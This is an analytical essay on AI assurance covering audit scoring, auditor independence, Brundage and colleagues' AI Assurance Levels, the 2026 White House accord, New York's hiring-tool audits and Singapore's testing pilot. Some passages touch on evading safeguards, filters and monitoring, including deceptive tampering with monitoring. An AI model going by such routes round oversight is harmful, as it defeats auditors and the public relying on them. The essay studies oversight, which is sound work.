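| Demonstration | A worked example at a fictitious firm | A prototype and an illustrative chatbot |

In the example from Lupo and colleagues, a firm uses the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot and a custom agent. Its board claims that the system maintains "data protection and adversarial resistance", which means resistance to deliberate attack. Seven tests support the claim, and the firm gives each a weight:

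- data protection = 0.35 × 78% + 0.35 × 85% + 0.20 × 95% + 0.10 × 90% = 85%
- resistance to attack = 0.50 × 70% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.20 × 90% = 77%
- overall = 0.60 × 85% + 0.40 × 77% = 81.8%

The 70% comes from a simulated attack in which three of ten attempts succeeded. Each part had to reach 80%, so resistance to attack failed. The overall score still passed the board's 80% threshold, so the status was "Green with Exceptions", with an obligation to fix the weakness.

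A green status is hard to justify here, because the board claimed both properties and the system lacked one of them by the firm's own standard. Averaging lets well-labelled files offset weak defences. If data protection had scored 96%, the overall score would have stayed above 80% even if seven of the ten attacks had succeeded.

Lupo and colleagues recognise that averages can hide failures, so they report exceptions separately. But a manager responsible for hundreds of agents may look only at the colours. It would be safer to withhold green whenever a necessary part of the claim has failed. The scores also depend on tests whose quality the framework does not check. Lupo and colleagues leave a working software implementation to future research.

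Zhao handles updates more directly. Each safety assertion includes a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the file tested. If someone changes the model, the fingerprint no longer matches, so the old result cannot be applied to the new version unnoticed. This would help a developer more than a hospital that uses a supplier's model over the internet and never has the file.

The software also calculates how changes affect earlier results. In the chatbot example, developers add 2,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 80% to 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95%:

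new accuracy = (8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

A release gate can then compare such figures with the developer's rules and block the new version if it doesn't meet them. The calculation avoids a full re-evaluation, but the average may be misleading. If users ask mostly about the new documents, the relevant accuracy is closer to 80%.

Assessing combined models is harder still. Zhao suggests that two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 could be given the lower score as a cautious estimate. But if the models never fail on the same input, both are right only 40% of the time, so the system's actual robustness depends on how it settles disagreements.

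After the chatbot's release, a monitoring service checks a sample of 1,000 answers and finds that factual errors have risen from 2% to 5%. The software alerts the engineers when the rate reaches 3% and restores the previous version when it exceeds 4%. But the likely cause in the example is that users have started asking about topics the documents cover poorly, and the previous version might do no better on the same questions. Software can detect the rise quickly, but someone still has to work out why it happened.

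To save time, the software rechecks only the parts of the case that depend on what changed. This works if the recorded links include every important effect. In the hospital, links between datasets and models would not connect version 5 to the review team's workload, so the software would test the new model, find an improvement and approve the release without checking the workload.

Zhao accepts that the framework works best with evidence that people can measure with confidence. For other questions, he proposes that an expert sign a written review. A developer could then require both a harmlessness score above 0.98 and an approved ethical review before release.

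### Slower work and blurred responsibility

Whole-system assurance takes longer because more people have to contribute and compare what they know. Going from five teams to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45, and any pair may share a risk, such as a breach that introduces bias. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the BIG argument requires a lot of evidence. An organisation with little time might learn more from a careful, narrow assessment than from a poor broad one.

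A wider scope can also make it unclear who is responsible. If a supplier, a security team and a fairness team all contribute to one case, each may believe that another has checked an assumption they share. For example, the supplier could blame the hospital for late readings, while the hospital could blame the supplier for a tool that couldn't handle them.

The University of York's *The BIG Argument* describes the approach as sustainable, scalable and practical, and argues that safety and innovation can advance together. The more convincing reply is that looking at the whole system can sometimes reduce the work of assuring one part of it, as the hard-wired backup at Sizewell B does for the software. The monitor on the drone's propeller commands may do the same for its AI model, but assessing the model alone would miss this.

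Habli and colleagues say that traceability provides a basis for accountability because it connects possible harms to requirements, metrics and data. Lee and colleagues propose separate roles, in which developers would build and update the case and government bodies or accredited third parties would check it. Oversight organisations would be able to trace changes through a registry of approved versions.

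These measures show how a case fits together and who reviews it, but they may still leave no one responsible for an assumption that several teams rely on. The housing agency should therefore name one person responsible for each such assumption, including the assumption that nobody has altered the records used in its fairness tests.

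## Independent assessors and the access they need

The person at the housing agency who is responsible for an assumption may also have chosen the tool, and may not want to find that the assumption is false. AI developers have the same conflict of interest on a larger scale. Brundage and colleagues warn that managers may press a safety team to narrow its work or approve a model early to meet a deadline. Even without that pressure, close colleagues may keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings.

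An outside assessor should feel less of this pressure and be more willing to question what insiders take for granted. But being outside the company is not enough. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, and both collapsed after accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues cite them to illustrate the danger of auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Independence depends on at least five things, and a developer that controls any of them can influence the result. The developer of the housing tool might do so as follows:

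| Question | How the developer could keep control |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | It hires the assessor and decides whether to hire the same one next year |
| Who sets the scope? | It asks for a check of overall accuracy, but not of accuracy for disabled applicants |
| Who sees what? | It supplies summary figures instead of the records behind them |
| Who may publish? | Its contract with the assessor lets it withhold a bad report |
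| Who checks the assessor? | Nobody does, so it can keep hiring a careless one |

### Who pays

Brundage and colleagues say that an assessor's fee should not depend on the findings, but that this rule is not sufficient because an assessor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI auditors would find such a limit hard to meet because few companies build the most capable models. A firm whose only clients were six AI companies paying equal amounts would get about 17% of its fees from each, so it would need other kinds of client to stay under the limit.

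One alternative is a common fund that developers would pay into, with someone else choosing the assessors. According to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a newsletter article that favours outside verification, Anthropic has called for pooled funding, licensing, and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Either arrangement could stop developers from rewarding lenient assessors with more work, but whoever ran the fund would gain influence over the assessors and would also have to be independent of the developers.

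Individual assessors can have conflicts of interest too. Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, so excluding them all could leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

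AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, already includes disclosure rules. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. He imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says the standard's check on employment does not cover pending job offers, recent jobs or past consulting.

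A stricter rule could cover job offers, but Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer. An assessor who wants to examine next year's models will need the developer's permission, even if the assessor discloses that dependence. Assessors with other work have less to lose if a developer withdraws access. In the online discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from the research organisation Redwood writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat".

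### Who sets the scope and who may publish

A developer that sets the scope of its own audit can get a favorable report without anyone lying. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that correctly finds that a company's main product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal tool with wider permissions. Another audit might confirm that the public service is secure while the files containing the model are poorly protected. A thief who copied those files could run the model without its safeguards. Readers could easily mistake either finding for a verdict on the whole company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider the company as a whole, choose their own measures, and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

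Lawmakers can also choose a bad scope. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the US Center for Democracy and Technology, describes eight factors for effective assessment and warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important ways in which AI creates risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, the scope of a New York City law on AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

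Publication matters because developers usually arrange outside assessments under confidential contracts. They can influence when an assessment happens and what becomes public, and sometimes they do not name the assessor.

Publishing only favourable assessments can make them much weaker evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing any one assessment, and a safe system has a 95% chance. A pass is then useful evidence, because it is 4.75 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. Now suppose the developer secretly hires three assessors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only a pass. An unsafe system has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, and a safe system is almost certain to get one. The published pass is now only about twice as likely for a safe system, even though every assessor worked as carefully as before.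 If developers had to disclose every assessment they commissioned, readers would see the failures too.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report might help someone attack the system. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditors would record any objections it has and their own replies.

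### What assessors need to see

Most outside assessors have "black-box" access, meaning they can give a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer can. "White-box" access also lets them examine the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" access lies in between. An assessor may also need a version of the model without its safeguards. If a filter blocks dangerous answers in the public product, testing only that product will not show what could happen once someone gets around the filter.

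Technical access alone would not reveal whether staff follow the company's safety policy. Auditors also need incident reports, records of decisions and interviews with the people involved. To check for large projects that the company has not mentioned, they can use compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its computing power. A secret training run would leave some of that computing power unaccounted for.

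Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a few people examine confidential material in a closed environment and take no part in decisions that could create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also work on the company's premises or use monitored devices. They also need to keep their tests secret from the company, because a developer that saw the questions could train its model on them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records.

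Access doesn't guarantee good evidence, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The people who first tested the hospital's early-warning tool had the patient records they needed, but the design of their test hid the problem with late readings.

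### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The level describes confidence in the audit's conclusions, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
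|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; safety cases; samples of training and test logs; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; failure to follow policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
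| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

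An auditor at AAL-1 might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is a modest claim, and the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluation organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare what staff do with what the policy requires. But they see only a sample. If one of a company's 40 internal systems is dangerous and the auditors choose ten at random, they have a 75% chance of missing the dangerous one, so finding no problems in the sample is weak support for a claim about all 40.

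The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, address deception. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues also require that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. They think AAL-4 might eventually be necessary to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side could trust the other's claims.

They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers.

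The levels make it harder to present three weeks of testing as a full investigation. But the lists of what each level can detect are expert judgements, not results from trials in which auditors searched for known problems. Some of the experts work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing. A trial would be feasible for AAL-1 and AAL-2. A company could hide a few faults in a test system and its records, then count how many the auditors found at each level.

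### What developers want from outsiders

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes three functions for outside assessors:

- **Confirmation:** they check how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions.
- **Robustness:** they test the developer's safety claims with methods of their own, which may include attempts to get around safeguards.
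- **Supplementation:** they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example in a specialised or classified field.

Confirmation can take several forms, and the hospital's late readings show why the choice matters. Assessors who repeated the original test on the same records would have confirmed the misleading result that the tool flagged 92% of seriously ill patients in time. Those who reviewed the method might have asked whether the test resembled conditions on the wards. Those who reviewed the whole argument might have questioned the assumption that the tool would receive the same information on the wards as in the test. Under the robustness function, assessors could have designed their own test using live data from the wards, which would probably have revealed the problem.

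The Forum reports that repeating a test can still reveal mistakes in how the developer ran it, biased scoring, or a model whose answers change with small differences in wording. Repeating a test is most useful when the result is surprising or close to a danger threshold. But an exact repeat may be impossible if it would expose company secrets, and a model can give different answers to the same question.

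Supplementation provides less independence than the other two functions. A biologist who designs a test on the developer's behalf and under its control is doing what ISO/IEC calls a first-party assessment, even if a university employs her. Her work may greatly improve the test, but the developer should not present it as an outside check.

The Forum and Brundage and colleagues also differ on who should control assessments. The Forum leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look. This helps developers direct scarce experts to the riskiest models, but it also lets them keep assessors away from awkward questions. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors extend their work to questions the developer had not asked.

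### Who checks the assessors

A hospital or housing agency that cannot judge an AI tool may also be unable to judge an assessor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and considers the case for making it a profession. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, contributing about £1 billion to the economy, but said third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market.

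The government's roadmap of September 2025 aims to improve that market. According to the blog post *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, the roadmap identifies quality, skills, access to information, and innovation as the obstacles. It considers three ways to raise quality: professional credentials for individuals, certification of assessment methods, and accreditation of firms through UKAS, the national accreditation body. Each addresses a different weakness, since a well-qualified assessor can use a poor method and a firm can apply a good method carelessly.

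The planned steps include a consortium to work on a code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and good practice on access to information. An £11 million fund would support new testing methods, with its first call for applications planned for spring 2026. These steps should make it easier to find a competent assessor, but the developer would still usually choose and pay the assessor.

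Setting standards now carries some risk, because nobody yet knows which tests of advanced AI work best. Brundage and colleagues warn against locking in immature methods. An accreditation body could sensibly start with rules for assessors' conduct, such as disclosing conflicts of interest, keeping adequate records and protecting confidential information. It could add requirements for particular tests as evidence about them accumulates.

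Assessors also need oversight after they qualify. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of publicly listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which would set standards with government approval, examine the quality of audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on it.

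### The White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, centred on independent audits and internal controls. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the commitment names no auditors and is not legally binding.

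The accord originally had no dates. In early December, the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out these deadlines and lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines do not include a date for the auditors to finish.

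The order of these steps creates two difficulties. First, an audit checks something against requirements set in advance, but the companies may hire their auditors a month before the internal standards are due. Because the companies will write those standards themselves, an auditor who checked only compliance with them could approve a company with low standards. Second, if a company hires its auditor on the last day of December, its board committee could meet within 31 days. A quick AAL-1 audit might just fit, but an AAL-2 audit would not.

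The deadlines also leave open what counts as an audit. A company might hire a firm to certify its management system under ISO/IEC 42001, or it might give auditors months of access to its models, records and staff. Both would involve external auditors, but only the second would be likely to reveal much about dangerous capabilities.

Some auditors want more rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and could benefit from an accreditation requirement, but her concern is reasonable because superficial audits have a price advantage when customers cannot tell them from thorough ones.

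Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. A voluntary scheme can start sooner than a law and can change as auditors learn. However, Brundage and colleagues warn that when only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the burden while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

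Under the accord, the companies could meet the December deadline by only naming their auditors, but outsiders would learn very little from that. Without waiting for a law, the companies could also use the announcement to publish the scope of the work, the access they have granted, the assurance level they are aiming for and the date of the first public summary.

### Insiders' knowledge and false comfort

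The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessment cannot replace a company's own safety work, because internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply. Its members have an interest in keeping control, but the point is sound. An outside expert in machine learning might never have thought to ask why the readings at the hospital arrived late, which a night nurse could have quickly explained.

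This is a better argument for giving outsiders access to insiders than for doing without outsiders. An assessor can interview the night nurse, and she may speak more freely to someone who does not manage her, if she is protected from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers from the UK and US governments found safety issues in AI models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. Those testers did not depend on the developers for income, so their success is only limited evidence that auditors paid by the developers would do as well.

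The more serious objection is that independent assessment can give false comfort. If people trust an outsider's report more than a developer's own, as they may, a poor outside report can do more harm. The Nimrod's safety case missed the key dangers even though it had an independent adviser. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", where the public believes an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. An AI company that passes an AAL-1 audit might benefit from the same misunderstanding.

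Stating the assurance level and the limits of the work should help, but only with people who read beyond the headline. What happens after a bad finding also matters. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen says that outside testing alone will not make the most advanced models safe. The housing agency could give an assessment some force through its contract, which would require the developer to fix any serious problem before the agency paid for the tool. The assessor would check the repair.

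## What trials show about usability and cost

An agency that hires an outside assessor also relies on the assessor's method, which may never have been properly tested. Kim and colleagues start from Kuehnert and colleagues' finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. Some of these tools may still work well, since their creators include experts who consulted the people concerned or asked users for feedback. Of the 82 tools that did come with some evidence, only two covered the whole life cycle of an AI system: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft.

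### The framework that Kim and colleagues tested

Kim and colleagues built their framework from four parts:

- **Responsibility matrix:** a table showing how much responsibility each role, from leaders to affected communities, has at each stage of the life cycle. It helps the assessor decide whom to question about what.
- **Interview protocol:** a set of questions for each role, to find out whether people carried out those responsibilities.
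- **Maturity matrix:** the four-level table of good practice, which the assessor uses to rate process and outcome.
- **Report template:** a structure for the findings, the grade and the recommendations.

One aspect the maturity matrix covers is whether the system fits the way the organisation works. The process is "lagging" if the team never considered how staff do the task today, and "industry-leading" if the team has considered this and has approval for how the system will fit in or what will have to change. The outcome is "lagging" if the existing way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. The same table provides the recommendations, since a team at one level can look up what the next level requires.

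The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
2. Access was adequate, but the system does not meet baseline industry expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and state-of-the-art industry standards.

Kim and colleagues took these standards from earlier tools and from their own experience building AI systems. A high grade therefore means that an organisation did what experienced people recommend, and the grade's value depends on whether those recommendations are right.

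### Two systems and six experts

Two members of the research team applied the framework to two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a private firm with more than 1,000 employees had already abandoned. They interviewed four people at the firm who between them had led, designed, developed and deployed the tool. The second was the housing tool, for which they interviewed seven people, including three of the caseworkers and other staff who would use it. Each interview lasted one to two hours.

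The first system also helped to shape the framework. The researchers used what they learned from the system's staff to write the maturity matrix, applied the matrix to the same system, and then filled gaps in the interview questions. Only the trial on the housing tool tested a framework that already existed, and the framework's creators ran that trial too.

Six outside experts heard a ten-minute presentation on the framework and then answered questions for an hour or more. Three had worked for large financial companies, two were lawyers at a car company and one was a director of a non-profit organisation. Most thought the framework was sound and easy to learn, but none of them had used it.

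An interviewee said the document tagger project came from the "aggressiveness" of the business in wanting to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. The team did not adequately consult the staff whose work the tool was meant to support, and one of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing and never went into service. Asking the framework's first questions at the start, about what problem the tool would solve and for whom, might have saved the firm most of the expense.

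Staff turnover at both organisations made it hard to reconstruct what had happened. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and the person who led the document project had not been there when the firm decided to build it. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation with little money for assurance should spend it early, when problems are cheaper to fix and people still remember why they made their decisions.

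The interviews also showed that the framework's questions can be hard to answer. One of the housing tool's users understood them in theory but found them so far from her usual way of thinking that she doubted she had been helpful. She thought people in need of housing might not understand them at all, but the researchers interviewed no housing applicants and so could not check. Rewording the questions might help, but rewording them for each person would make it harder to compare systems.

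The experts disagreed about how easily assessors would make mistakes. Three thought differences in skill or judgement could cause errors, and one of them said the consequences could be "quite severe" for a risky system. Another expert found the framework too high-level.

A lawyer at the car company doubted that firms would take part and could not "fathom" any past employer submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business and the system better. Several experts thought an industry-specific version would be more attractive. Others suggested asking people fewer questions about stages they had not worked on, or replacing some interviews with emails. These changes would save time, but assessors would have less chance to follow up vague answers by email.

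This trial shows that interviews can bring out serious problems and that two researchers could carry out the process in two very different organisations. But the staff already knew about the problems they described, and everyone knew that the document tagger project had failed. Finding warning signs in a failed project is easier than predicting which projects will fail. A trial that included successful projects might have found many of the same signs in those too.

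The trial also left half of the framework largely untested. Kim and colleagues could not properly assess outcomes because they did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. An assessor given so little material by a real client would arguably have to assign the lowest grade, for inadequate access. The researchers also studied work that was already complete, found their experts through personal contacts and referrals, and had no comparison group. They acknowledge all these limits. The framework would still count as validated in the tally by Kuehnert and colleagues.

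### New York's law on hiring tools

One reason to make assurance compulsory is that firms might not volunteer for it. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must commission an independent audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

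The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next stage, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 (four-fifths) suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply.

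Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied what employers did in the first few months. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published a report.

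Nobody can tell how many of the other employers in these figures broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules limit this to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit, but it would need one if it gave the score slightly more weight.

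Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. When a report is missing, the employer may have no such tool, may have decided the law does not apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

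Employers' discretion probably also affected which results became public. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

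An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to keep it private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. A law that required publication but protected employers who fixed the problem might have produced more honest reports.

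### What the published audits leave out

Even the published reports are weak evidence that a tool is fair. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They identify flaws including missing applicant data and measures that do not match how employers use the tools.

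Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often put a published impact ratio above the four-fifths level when the true ratio was below it. In an invented example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the published ratio is 0.84. The tool also selects 10 of another 40 applicants, who did not state their sex. If all 40 are women, the tool selects 52 of 140 women, or 37%, and the true ratio is 0.74.

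The choice of measure can hide even more disparity. When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women do, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

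Applicants would have trouble finding these reports, let alone spotting such flaws. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. The city keeps no central collection of the audits, and some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record of any change. Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and turning them into comparable data.

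### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and at first relied on complaints. This was unlikely to work well, because applicants seldom know how an employer weighs a tool's score. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work over the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When state auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

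This is partly because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These could help determine whether an employer has wrongly declared itself outside the law, which searching its website cannot do. The department also now has more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from it in general.

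Even with better enforcement, employers could use a biased tool once they had published its ratios. It is also unknown whether the law has reduced discrimination. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, but the people who now make those decisions may be more or less biased than the software. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how these tools affect employees, which may provide some of the missing evidence.

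New York's experience is useful evidence of what happens when the people under scrutiny decide whether the rules apply to them and which results to release. It is a poor guide to what a thorough assessment can achieve, because the audits cover only one kind of bias and two characteristics.

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025 a Singaporean government body and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a voluntary scheme that paired 17 organisations that used or sold generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the testers examined the whole application, not just its underlying model. Unlike Kim and colleagues, the testers ran technical tests and did not assess how the organisation had managed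 the project.

Even deciding what to test was hard, because there are long lists of possible AI risks but few precedents for what counts as a good answer in a particular job. Some pairs started from a general list and narrowed it down, while others started from what mattered most to the organisation and its users. The second approach was often faster, but an organisation might later have to justify leaving some risks out.

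The most common difficulty was finding suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 organisations reported. Standard benchmarks didn't cover a company's internal documents, and past records often needed new labels from an expert. Five pairs had trouble with confidentiality, privacy or security, and five with technical access or the application's speed. Four had trouble getting enough of the experts' time, and four could not see clearly what happened inside the application. Three found that the same input could produce different results.

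Changi General Hospital's AI application shows why experts were needed. It summarises medical reports and recommends how often patients should have follow-up examinations. A general quality score might count every fact equally, so a summary with 19 of 20 facts right would score 95%. But if the missing fact was the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, the summary could be useless. Only someone who knew the work would think to treat that fact differently.

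The hospital's testers also checked the steps before the final answer. They compared the facts the model had extracted with an expert's list, then worked out what the medical guidelines would recommend from those facts. If the facts were right but the recommendation was wrong, the error had to be in the later step. This took more effort than checking only the final answer, but it made errors easier to trace and fix.

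Most tests in the pilot were small, with a few hundred cases. They could find common faults but would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. If failures occur independently, the chance of seeing at least one in n prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 3% for 300 prompts and 63% for 10,000. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. A guest article in the report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, mistakenly says that about 10,000 are enough for that level of confidence.

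The pilot shows that outside testers can examine real applications within weeks when the organisation cooperates. It does not show how good the applications were or whether they improved, because the organisers chose not to see the test results. That choice may have made companies easier to recruit, but it removed the most useful evidence. AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* describes voluntary testing guidelines that followed, covering the risks of invented answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack.

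### Hours and money

Few people have published what assurance costs. The available figures describe very different work:

| Work | Published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about two systems, by Kim and colleagues | 11 interviews of one to two hours, so 11 to 22 hours in total | Preparation, analysis, writing the report and any examination of data or code |
| Testing one application in Singapore | Often 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, for both sides together; a few needed hundreds of hours | Money costs, and any review of how the organisation managed the project |
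| Finding and processing New York's bias audits, by Gerchick and colleagues | Hundreds of hours for six researchers | The cost of the audits themselves |
| A limited audit of a leading AI company, by Brundage and colleagues | $300,000 to $600,000 | This is an estimate, not a recorded cost |

Kim and colleagues do not report costs in money, and Wright and colleagues do not give a price for a bias audit. The Singapore report says participants did not share their computing costs consistently, though the costs do not seem to have been large.

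At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, a typical test in Singapore would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 in staff time. A large hospital could afford that for an important application, but a small charity might not be able to. Tests would probably cost more in ordinary use, because the short timetable kept these ones small. A full assessment would also need interviews, a review of documents and a second visit to check whether the organisation had fixed any problems.

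The firm with the document tagger presumably spent far more on building it than a few early interviews would have cost, but Kim and colleagues report neither amount, so the saving is unknown. Without both figures, a manager cannot tell whether early assurance usually pays for itself or would have done so only in this case.

### A study that would test assurance

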